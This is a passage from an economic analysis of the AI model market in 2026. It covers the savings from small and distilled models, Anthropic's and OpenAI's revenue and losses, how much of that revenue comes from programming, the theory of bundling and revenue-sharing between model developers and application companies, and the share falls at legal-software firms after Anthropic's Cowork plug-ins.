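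*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that small models could handle 40 percent of the calls in one open-source agent, 60 percent in another and 70 percent in a third. These estimates are judgements about what the calls involve, and nobody had converted the agents to test them. If each small-model call costs a twentieth as much and all calls are the same size, replacing 40 percent of them cuts the bill by 38 percent, and replacing 70 percent cuts it by about two thirds. Real savings would probably be smaller, since the calls that still need the large model are likely to be longer.

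To make the conversion, the developer records the calls an agent makes, removes private information and groups similar calls. The developer then picks a small model for each group and trains it on the examples. By the paper's rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The large model produces this training data during its normal work, which partly solves Garfinkel's problem of scarce data.

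One way to train a small model is distillation, in which it learns to imitate a larger model's outputs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling an 8-billion-parameter model took about 622 hours of graphics processor time, compared with an estimated 1.2 million hours to train such a model from scratch. At $2 an hour, that is about $1,200 instead of $2.4 million. The smaller figure doesn't include the cost of training the larger model.

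If F were $1,200, the break-even threshold would be about 155,000 tasks instead of 625 million. But computing is only part of F, because people still have to check the examples, test the model and keep it running. If that work costs $200,000, the threshold is 25 million tasks, which many more companies could still reach than before.

The NVIDIA researchers concede that running costs could cancel the advantage. A supplier of a general-purpose model can keep its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. The example's figure of $2 per thousand tasks assumes the machine is always busy. If it is busy only a fifth of the time, the cost rises to $10 and the saving is gone. The researchers say the answer depends on the case, though they expect better scheduling software to help.

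Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, go further and propose replacing the large general-purpose model with "societies" of small expert models. A small general model would divide each question among the relevant experts, a process called routing, and check their answers against one another. A question about diabetic kidney disease might go to models for diabetes, kidneys and drug interactions.

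To train the experts cheaply, they extract a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as which drug treats which disease, from a field's literature. Software then follows chains of connected facts to generate practice problems, and rewards the model for reasoning along the right chain. A 14-billion-parameter medical model trained this way beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions in the team's tests. If the method works in other fields, it could lower F for thousands of experts at once. But many fields have no agreed set of facts to put in a graph, and it is hard to imagine one for negotiating a lease or calming a customer.

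Belova and colleagues argue that developers should aim for sufficient skill at a job instead of maximum generality. They propose choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance to energy use and cost. But this ratio sets no minimum score, so a model that scores 60 at a cost of 1 beats a model that scores 95 at a cost of 2, even though few hospitals would want the first one. The break-even rule is better because it sets the required score and then minimises the cost.

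Some of their evidence also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They cite an 11-fold gap between the prices of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the market is splitting into premium and commodity intelligence. But both are general-purpose models, so customers can get much of the saving by sending easy work to a cheap general model, without building a specialised model for each field.

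### Whether cheap copies starve the originals

A distilled model needs a larger model to learn from. If customers use the large model just long enough to copy the abilities they need, its developer may never recover the cost of training it, and there may be no better model to copy later.

If an agent moves 70 percent of its calls to small models, the supplier of the large model loses 70 percent of its revenue from that customer. The supplier would recover that revenue only if the customer ran 3.3 times as many tasks as before. The customer would then spend 12 percent more in total than it did originally, because the small models also cost money. Use may well grow that much. Belova and colleagues themselves expect that if small models made AI 90 percent cheaper to run, new uses would absorb the savings.

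So far, copies don't seem to be the main threat to the large models on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks, and that newer models from rival developers take about four fifths of what it loses. Price competition accounts for almost none of the loss. Models they could not match to a known version, mostly small or adapted by hobbyists, carried between 3 and 19 percent of the traffic after mid-2024. But these figures don't include companies that run distilled models on their own machines, so much of the copying could be missing from them.

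The marketplace's revenue also grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale a year later earned about as much as before, despite having a much smaller share of that revenue.

Developers can partly protect themselves by forbidding customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, although this is hard to enforce, or by distilling their own models and selling the small versions. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may be one reason the price of high scores has fallen so quickly. A copy also reproduces only what a model can do now. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses 96 percent of its value in a year, while the capability its developer carries into later versions loses only 39 to 50 percent.

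Even so, cheap copies made by distillation probably reduce investment. Zhang and colleagues find that competing developers already invest too little from society's point of view. Developers have a reason to overspend because they gain partly by taking customers from rivals, but this is outweighed by the benefits customers get without paying for them, which weaken the incentive to invest. This result depends on a simplified model of demand and pricing. If it is right, distillation makes the shortfall worse, because customers get even more benefits without paying the original developer.

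Copying would do the most damage if general-purpose models improved more slowly. With prices falling by 70 percent a year, the $5 million system needs 1.3 billion tasks a year. If prices fell by only 8 percent a year, the rate at which chips improved after 2008, it would need about 240 million. Many more customers could then afford to leave, and they would have no reason to come back for a better model a few months later.

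## What general-purpose model companies earn, and from what

The market link holds only if customers pay for the new kinds of work that general-purpose models learn to do. Revenue has grown at two of the main sellers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

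The table combines figures from Anthropic's filing with OpenAI's results. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gathered the OpenAI results from press reports.

| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% | 18% | almost 50% |
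| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Operating margin is operating profit or loss as a share of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both report an adjusted version that leaves out share-based pay, the shares they give employees. Anthropic also leaves out non-cash charges for charitable donations. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

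Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Its operations still brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's customers are therefore paying for its current operations, though not yet for its $895 billion of spending commitments. OpenAI's revenue covers less than half of its costs, so the company still depends on investors who expect it to earn more.

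Anthropic's lead in revenue is partly due to accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came through cloud companies, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, a Chinese analysis of the filing. If that percentage held in the third quarter, the cloud companies would have to keep about 85 percent of their Claude sales for accounting to explain the whole lead.

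### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times its operating loss. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion on a note that converts into ten million shares, each worth $100. If the shares rise to $300, the lender's claim is worth $3 billion. The company has to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it hasn't paid anyone anything, and the loss grows as investors value the company more highly.

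The same charge explains $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026. It also explains $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025, which *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes. The charge reflects a real loss to existing shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares. But it takes no money away from research or data centres, so operating results and cash flow are better measures of what Anthropic can reinvest.

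### New fields and deeper spending

Revenue can grow because customers buy new kinds of work or because they spend more on the kinds they already buy. Only growth from new kinds of work is direct evidence that breadth enlarges the market. If a bank has Claude write ten times as much code as last year, that suggests Claude is good at programming, or can do more of it without supervision.

Anthropic's accounts divide revenue by how customers pay, so they don't show what kind of work customers paid for. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. Usage-based bills rise when an agent spends longer on the same kind of job.

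Anthropic also publishes its net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with what they spent a year earlier. The figure was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning those customers were spending about nine times as much. If that rate applied to the whole company, existing customers would account for about 70 percent of the growth in quarterly revenue since the third quarter of 2025. The true share is uncertain, partly because Anthropic leaves individual subscribers out of the retention figure.

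Even an exact retention figure wouldn't show how much of the growth came from new fields. Suppose the bank spent $1 million on programming last year. If it spends $9 million on programming this year, its retention is 900 percent and none of the growth comes from a new field. If it instead spends $6 million on programming and $3 million on checking loan documents, its retention is still 900 percent, but three eighths of the growth comes from a new field.

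The growth in customers is just as ambiguous. The number of Anthropic customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months, and they supplied 74 percent of the company's revenue over that period. These customers presumably come from many industries, but they may all be buying help with programming, since banks, drug companies and supermarket chains all employ programmers.

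OpenAI's recent growth came mostly from businesses. Greg Brockman, its president, said that enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up more than half of the total. If both statements refer to quarterly revenue, businesses supplied at least $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. Again, these figures show who the customers are but not what they use the models for. The one source of growth outside programming that 金融界 mentions is demand for image models from developers and businesses that use OpenAI's API.

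OpenAI has also begun to sell advertising in ChatGPT. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that by August the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The adverts earn money from conversations people were already having, so they don't require the model to do any new kind of work.

### How much of the money comes from software

Anthropic last gave a revenue figure for its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. The agent's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was then more than $2.5 billion, or about 18 percent of the company's $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Claude Code's run-rate revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year, while the whole company's had grown from about $9 billion. Claude Code therefore supplied at least a quarter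 of the company's growth in those six weeks, more than its share of the total.

Software almost certainly accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue than Claude Code does, because other companies build programming tools on Claude and pay Anthropic to use the model. Some customers use Claude Code for work other than software, which partly offsets this difference. NASA engineers, for example, used it to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars.

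Heavy users of Claude Code bring Anthropic far more revenue than business users who don't use it. In the third quarter, people with business accounts who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of those who did use it cost up to $1,500 a month, about 20 times as much. These figures exaggerate the difference between typical users, because they compare the average of one group with the top of another.

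PitchBook (2026), an investment-data company, credits Claude Code with 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, had published the same figure for Anthropic in December 2025. Menlo owns shares in Anthropic and gains if other investors think the company dominates its market, so its estimate needs confirmation from someone without a stake. The figure also measures Anthropic's share of the programming market, so it doesn't show how much of the company's revenue comes from programming.

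Usage studies address the question more directly, though they count conversations or text instead of money. In a September 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists, only about 4 percent of messages concerned programming. In Anthropic's Economic Index from the same month, computer and mathematical work made up 36 percent of conversations in the Claude app and 44 percent of API use. Both studies predate most of the growth in agents. On OpenRouter, the marketplace discussed earlier, programming makes up half of the classified text.

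Shares of use can differ greatly from shares of revenue. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may pay nothing, while someone using a programming agent may pay for hundreds of model calls in an afternoon. In the example above, the five programmers would make up less than 5 percent of the users but account for half of the revenue.

Emarketer, a market-research firm, forecasts that 5.4 percent of US internet users will use Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and 36.6 percent will use OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet Anthropic had about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. ChatGPT's wide use for everyday questions has so far brought in less revenue than Claude's popularity with businesses.

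### The first field or the main one

One reading of these figures is that programming is the first field where language models earn substantial revenue, and that others will follow. Programming suits language models unusually well, because code is text and a computer can test whether it works. Programmers are also quick to try new tools. Anthropic says in its filing that developers often start using Claude by themselves and then spread it through their organisations, so revenue from programming may lead to revenue from other uses.

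Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, in January 2026. Its adoption has outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The accounting firm PwC reports that Claude helped cut one insurance-underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Adoption isn't revenue, however, and people had already learned from Claude Code what an agent could do before Cowork launched.

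The other reading is that a broad model is earning most of its money in one field, coding. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth. Users without Claude Code spend little, which also supports this reading. Anthropic would need 11 million more of them, at $75 a month each, to add $10 billion a year. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, which at the same rate would bring in about $420 million a year.

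The second reading fits the present figures better, though they don't establish that programming supplies more than half of Anthropic's revenue. Under this reading, companies could still have a commercial reason to build general-purpose models, because broad training may be the reason Claude is good at programming, as it seems to be for OpenAI's o3. But breadth would then earn money by improving one product, which gives little support to the market link in its original form.

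Revenue figures by field would help settle the question if companies gave them in dollars, not only in percentages. Suppose a company earns $48 billion from software and $32 billion from other fields, and a price war then cuts its software revenue to $32 billion. The share from other fields rises from 40 to 50 percent, even though revenue from them hasn't grown. If revenue from other fields instead grew from $32 billion to $64 billion while software revenue also grew, that would be strong evidence of a widening market.

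If average spending by people who don't write software rose from $75 to several hundred dollars as models improved at office work, programming would look like the first of many fields. It would look like the main one if that average stayed near $75 while programmers' bills kept rising. Retention among customers who never bought programming tools would be another good test, because their growth couldn't come from code.

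Any such breakdown would need a rule for borderline cases. If an accountant asks Claude to write a short program that reconciles two ledgers, a market estimate based on wages should count the work as accounting, because the employer would otherwise have paid for accounting work. Sorting by product would probably count it as software, under Claude Code, and make the business look narrower than it is.

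### Revenue after new releases

Anthropic's growth has varied widely during 2026. The run-rate revenue figures in the table come from Axios and Sacra, except the May figure, which comes from Willison (2026). The July figure is from Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Sacra's October figure is an estimate.

| Period in 2026 | Run-rate at the start | Run-rate at the end | Average monthly growth |
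|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-February | $9 billion | $14 billion | 37% |
| Mid-February to late May | $14 billion | $47 billion | 42% |
| Late May to end of July | $47 billion | $65 billion | 17% |
| August to October | $65 billion | $80 billion | 7% |

Run-rates deserve some caution. Willison repeats an anonymous claim, reported in Axios, that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had not limited its employees' use of Claude. At the May run-rate, that bill would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue. Landymore notes that the $50 billion run-rate OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier.

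Anthropic's fastest growth could have come from a broader range of products or from its coding product. The company broadened its range by launching Cowork in January, but Claude Code's revenue more than doubled within weeks of that launch.

The later slowdown is harder to explain by breadth, because Claude could presumably still do the same kinds of work over the summer. Mowshowitz attributes it to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with their rivals. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps the data customers send to another model, Fable, and the possibility that people use less AI in summer.

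Adding the two companies' revenues together helps separate market growth from competition for customers. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue must have been about $5.7 billion, since it grew 18 percent to reach $6.7 billion in the second. Combined revenue was therefore about $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. Anthropic's share rose from 45 to 63 percent in the second quarter and stayed there in the third. Combined revenue grew by slightly more dollars in the third quarter than in the second, so Anthropic's growth slowed because it had stopped gaining on OpenAI, not because total spending on the two companies' models had slowed.

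A rise in revenue after a release is weak evidence that generality caused it, since greater skill or autonomy could also explain it. Prices may also change with a release. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, according to Anthropic. Customers who switched would have to run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

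Anthropic says demand has exceeded its available computing power, so its revenue can also rise when a data centre opens, even if its models haven't changed. The $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter probably raised revenue somewhat in this way. It was an expensive way to grow, since revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

A better test would compare revenue from different fields after a single release. Suppose a new model becomes good enough to prepare tax returns but is no better than the old one at programming, and the two models cost the same to run. If generality enlarges the market, revenue from tax work should rise soon after the release while programming revenue stays on its earlier trend. If programming revenue rises just as much, the cause is more likely to be extra capacity, a competitor's problems or a good marketing campaign. Anthropic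 and OpenAI could run this comparison on their own billing records if they can separate tax work from programming.

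## Who keeps the revenue when products run on general-purpose models

When a law firm pays for a contract-review service that runs on Claude, the service's owner keeps part of the money and pays the rest to Anthropic. Only Anthropic's part can help pay for a better Claude. But the owner has little reason to improve the service if Anthropic collects most of the gain.

### A loop with two investors

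Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described this relationship in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, final version 1995), a paper about technologies such as the steam engine and the semiconductor, which many industries adapt to their own needs. A better chip gives other companies more reason to design products around it, and each new product gives the chipmaker more reason to improve the chip.

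The market argument has a formal version with two investors instead of one. If application companies invest 0.8 percent more when a developer invests 1 percent more, and the developer responds just as strongly to their investment, the loop strength is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

The theory also predicts that both sides will invest too little. Suppose a developer and an application company split a product's revenue equally, and each could make an improvement that costs $18 million. Either improvement alone would bring in an extra $20 million. Both together would bring in $50 million, because a better product benefits more from a better model. Both are worth making, since together they cost $36 million. But even if the application company makes its improvement, the developer's would add only another $30 million. The developer would get half of that, so it would spend $18 million to earn $15 million.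 The application company faces the same choice, so neither invests. Changing the split doesn't help, because each company would need at least 60 percent of the revenue to cover its cost.

When many industries use the same technology, more of the gain from one industry's spending goes to the others. If banks buy better AI products and the developer improves its model in response, law firms benefit without having paid the banks anything. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that innovation in both the general technology and the products built on it comes too slowly when the companies deal with each other only through ordinary sales. One remedy is for a single company to own both.

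### One price for many abilities

A developer that sells directly to customers can also earn more from breadth through its pricing. A subscription to ChatGPT or Claude is a bundle, since one price covers writing, programming, spreadsheets and much else. Bakos and Brynjolfsson, in *Bundling Information Goods*, a paper from 1999, explain why a bundle can earn more than separate sales. Suppose two firms would pay these amounts for two AI tools:

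| | Contract review | Programming help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | $90 | $30 | $120 |
| Software firm | $30 | $90 | $120 |

If the seller charges $90 for each tool, each firm buys one and the seller earns $180. At $30 each, both firms buy both tools and the seller earns $120. But if the seller offers the two tools together for $120, both firms buy and the seller earns $240, because they value the pair equally even though they value each tool differently.

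The effect grows with the size of the bundle, because a buyer's high and low valuations average out. Suppose a buyer's valuation of any tool is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $100. A seller of single tools does best at a price of $50, which half of buyers will pay, so it earns $25 per potential buyer. Two tools sold together for $82 earn about $27 each per potential buyer. A very large bundle earns almost $50 per tool, because nearly all buyers value it at close to the average of $50 per tool and will pay a price just below that.

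All this assumes that an extra copy costs the seller almost nothing. If supplying one firm with one tool costs $30, the bundle in the table and separate sales each earn a profit of $120. Above $30, separate sales earn more. In the example with valuations up to $100, Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that bundling is more profitable than separate sales only if a copy costs less than about $14 for two goods, or about $41 for a very large number. If 99 percent of buyers have no use for any given good, the limit for a large bundle is only 41 cents.

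Running an AI model costs money with each use, but including an ability that a customer never uses costs almost nothing. The 41-cent limit is therefore too strict for AI. Heavy use is a bigger problem, because a subscriber on a flat fee has no reason to avoid jobs that cost more to run than they are worth. Developers respond by charging for use, which is how Anthropic earns most of its revenue. Customers who pay for each job are not buying a bundle in this sense.

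The 1999 theory also assumes a single seller. *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 2000) extends it to competing sellers and argues that bundling can give an advantage even without economies of scale or scope. However, a company could get the same benefit without a general-purpose model by putting a thousand narrow systems behind one subscription.

### Bargaining over a shared product

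Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the deal between the producer of a general-purpose model and a company that adapts it to one field. The two first agree on the producer's share of the revenue. The producer then builds the model, and the specialist company raises its quality for that field. Revenue equals the final quality, and each company pays its own costs. If the producer's share is 80 percent and the specialist raises the quality from 21 to 25, the producer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

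In the simplest version, costs rise with the square of the improvement:

producer's cost = c₀ × α₀²

specialist's cost = c₁ × (α₁ − α₀)²

Each company keeps improving the product until the next step would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, which gives:

α₀ = δ / 2c₀

α₁ = α₀ + (1 − δ) / 2c₁

The table applies these formulas to a case where improvements cost the specialist half as much as they cost the producer (c₀ = 0.01 and c₁ = 0.005). The amounts are in millions of dollars.

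| Producer's share | Spent on the general model | Revenue | Producer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 67% | 11 | 67 | 33 | 17 |
| 42% | 4 | 79 | 29 | 29 |
| 33% | 3 | 83 | 25 | 33 |
| One company owns both | 25 | 150 | 75 in total | |

A producer that could dictate terms would take 67 percent of the revenue rather than all of it, because a specialist with no share would do no work. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers write iPhone apps and shares the revenue. The two companies make equal profits when the producer takes 42 percent, and their combined profit is highest when it takes 33 percent. But every split produces much less revenue than a single owner would, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory predicts. The producer also spends less on the general model when it gives up part of the revenue, even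 if sharing raises its profit.

The producer spends more on the general model when the model serves more fields. Suppose the producer has ten identical specialists instead of one and takes 42 percent from each. Its spending on the general model rises a hundredfold, from about $4.5 million to about $450 million, because every improvement now earns money in ten fields. This is the strongest formal support for the market argument so far. The size of the increase depends on how fast costs rise with quality, and would be about 32-fold if they rose with the cube of quality. It also depends on an improvement helping every field equally, which the experiments on transfer between maths, code and puzzles give reason to doubt.

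Laufer and colleagues find that specialists respond to a general-purpose model in one of three ways. Some contribute to it, for example by training it on years of loan records. Some free-ride on the developer's work by selling the model without improving it. Others abstain because no deal would benefit them. Companies that add little to the model are the easiest for its developer to replace. In *After Anthropic, AI’s low-calorie growth is over*, Monasterio (2026) warns that AI companies with no real advantage should expect to lose.

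The game doesn't let a developer start selling the specialist's product itself or let a specialist switch to another developer's model, though both moves matter in practice.

### Developers that compete with their customers

A developer has a strong reason to enter its customers' markets. Using the numbers in the table, it would earn more by doing the specialist's work itself than from its best deal with the specialist, unless the work cost it more than six times what it costs the specialist. This assumes the specialist stops competing. Entry would be less attractive if the specialist moved to a rival model and kept competing.

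Investment banking is a good test because the customers are rich and the start-ups depend heavily on model developers. Rogo sells banks an "AI analyst" that finds company data, updates financial models and prepares client documents. It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, takes data from services such as Capital IQ and PitchBook, and produces files for Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint. 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, points out that Rogo owns none of these essential parts. Yet Rogo's valuation rose from $750 million to $2 billion in the three months to April 2026. Between February and August, its clients increased from 150 to more than 300 and its users from 25,000 to more than 40,000.

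Anthropic sells Claude products for the same kind of work. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports that revenue is rising at Rogo and its rival Hebbia, despite persistent questions about whether Anthropic and OpenAI will wipe out the finance start-ups.

However, rising revenue doesn't show who keeps the money. Rogo charges per user, while model developers mostly charge by usage. Suppose a start-up charges $1,000 a month per user and pays a developer $200 of that for model calls. If its agents then do three times as much work at the same price per call, it pays $600 and keeps $400 instead of $800. The start-up could keep adding users while passing a growing share of its revenue to the developer. Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel, would eventually like to charge for results, such as a finished report, so that the company earns more when its agents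 do more.

In an interview summarised in 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, Stengel argues that model developers will never build much of what banks need. A bank working on a merger holds information that could move share prices, so it must be able to reconstruct every action for a regulator. It also needs a "data room", where the two companies can exchange documents securely. Stengel thinks niches like these could bring Rogo $5 billion in revenue, but that Anthropic would consider them too small to pursue.

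Anthropic would probably regard $5 billion as more than that, since it is about 7 percent of the company's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Stengel is more convincing about the effort involved. Rogo sends former bankers and engineers to work in its clients' offices. At one client, Baird, it installed about 600 seats and trained people on site for months before 95 percent of them were using the product. A model developer could do the same, but it would need a large staff for every field it entered.

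### The share falls of February 2026

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork. One of them reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Shares in companies that sell information and software to lawyers fell sharply on 3 February.

Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* gives the share price falls and the share of each company's operating profit that comes from legal work. The revenue figures, which exclude the effects of buying and selling businesses, come from Thomson Reuters (2026), dpa-AFX's *RELX PLC 9-month Underlying Revenue Rises; Confirms FY26 Outlook* (2026) and Wolters Kluwer (2026).

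| Company | Fall on 3 February | Profit from legal work | Later revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | 16% | 45% | 10% (third quarter) |
| RELX | 14% | 10–13% | 7% (first nine months) |
| Wolters Kluwer | 13% | 10–13% | 6% (first nine months) |

The legal plug-in alone can't explain these falls. It did no legal research, which is the core of Thomson Reuters' and RELX's legal businesses. RELX's percentage loss in value was also larger than its legal business's share of its profit. Software companies with little connection to law fell too, including Salesforce and Adobe. A news report carried by LexisNexis, which RELX owns, says RELX shares had almost halved from their peak a year earlier. Investors were probably reacting to the possibility that Anthropic could enter one field of office work after another. Analysts at Morningstar, whose own shares fell 8 percent the same day,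 thought the falls were excessive.

Revenue has held up since then. At Thomson Reuters, revenue from legal professionals grew 9 percent in the third quarter, to $788 million. The company's operating profit fell 22 percent, mainly because the previous year's figure included a one-off gain from a sale. Its profit margin before interest, tax, depreciation and similar charges barely changed, from 35.8 percent to 35.5 percent.

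Nine months of growth doesn't prove that investors were wrong. Recurring sales, such as subscriptions, bring in 88 percent of Thomson Reuters' revenue, so unhappy customers would leave slowly. Share prices also depend on profits many years ahead. If investors require a return of 8 percent and cut their forecast of permanent growth from 4 percent to just over 3.2 percent, a company's shares should lose about 16 percent of their value. Such a small drop in growth would be hard to detect in three quarters of results.

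LegalZoom, which sells legal documents to people who handle their own affairs, did worse. Its shares fell nearly 20 percent on 3 February. *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact* (Killacky, 2026) compared it with the three companies in the table and found that only LegalZoom's shares kept falling after the first drop. By 6 May they had lost 34 percent since the start of the year. A general-purpose model can draft a standard document without a legal database, so LegalZoom had less protection from competition.

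Bundling makes a model developer's entry more dangerous to specialists, even when the developer's product is worse. Bakos and Brynjolfsson note that a weaker product inside a bundle can win more customers than a better one sold alone. Suppose a legal team would value a specialist's contract-review service at $500 a month and Anthropic's plug-in at $350. If the team already pays for Claude, the plug-in costs nothing extra, so the specialist can charge no more than $150. Even if it keeps the customer, it may lose most of its revenue.

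### What limits the developers' share

Developers can't collect much from a product company that can easily change models. Rogo divides its work among several models. Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* reports that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, also uses models from OpenAI and other suppliers. If a product earns $100 per customer with the best model and $95 with a rival model that costs $10, the best model's developer can charge at most $15, even if the product couldn't exist without a model. If an open-weight model with the same quality as the rival costs only $2 to run, the limit falls to $7.

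Companies that own data have more bargaining power, because a bank can't replace a record of past mergers by choosing another model. Hasan and colleagues argue that as general AI gets cheaper, complements such as good data, specialised tools and human oversight become more valuable. The London Stock Exchange Group, Daloopa and PitchBook supply financial data to AI developers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) says data providers also sell to specialised start-ups, so they earn money whether the AI developers or the start-ups win.

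Some money flows from AI developers to data owners. Third-quarter revenue at the Reuters news business rose 12 percent from a year earlier, which trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) attributes to fees for using its news to train AI. But the increase was $25 million, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in that quarter. Thomson Reuters is also discussing with customers how it might sell its own language model, Thomson LLM.

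Established customer relationships also protect product companies. Rogo recently raised about $30 million from banks including Citi, Barclays and BNP Paribas, which gives those banks a stake in its success. But Anthropic has customer relationships too. A bank whose programmers already use Claude can try Anthropic's finance tools without finding a new supplier.

### How much comes back

Few product companies publish what they pay for models, but Thomson Reuters's total spending on generative AI gives a rough upper limit for an established business. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* reports that the company expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in 2026. A total near $200 million would be about 3 percent of yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Much of that presumably pays the company's own engineers,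 so OpenAI and other suppliers probably receive less than 3 percent. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters unveils US$500 million share buyback plan* (2026) says worries about rising AI costs have weighed on the share price, so the amount may be growing.

A start-up whose product is mostly model calls must pay a much larger share of its revenue, perhaps the 20 to 60 percent in the per-user example. When a model developer sells directly to customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, it keeps everything except what any cloud partner takes. The return to general-purpose models therefore depends more on who sells AI products than on how much customers spend on them.

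The developers' share of this spending weakens the feedback only if it falls, as with a company's share of its market. Suppose spending on AI products doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion while price competition cuts the developers' share from 30 to 20 percent. Their revenue rises only from $30 billion to $40 billion, so this part of the loop has a strength of about 0.4, compared with 1 if their share had stayed constant.

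Model developers can protect their share of revenue by entering more fields themselves, but the threat of entry may discourage others from building on their models. A start-up that expects Anthropic to copy its product within a year will invest less in it, or build it to run on any model. The developer then keeps more of the revenue from each sale but has fewer companies finding new uses for its model.

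## Profitable AI confined to one field

Many companies do well selling AI to a single field, which is an objection to the market argument. The objection is weaker for companies that rent a general-purpose model, because their fees help to pay for its successor. Companies that train their own specialised models, for example to rank adverts, are stronger counterexamples because they pay nothing to a developer such as Anthropic.

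Some companies are hard to classify because they keep changing the AI models they use. Harvey, a legal AI start-up, moved from a tuned model to general-purpose ones, then partly back to tuned models.

### How Harvey changed its models

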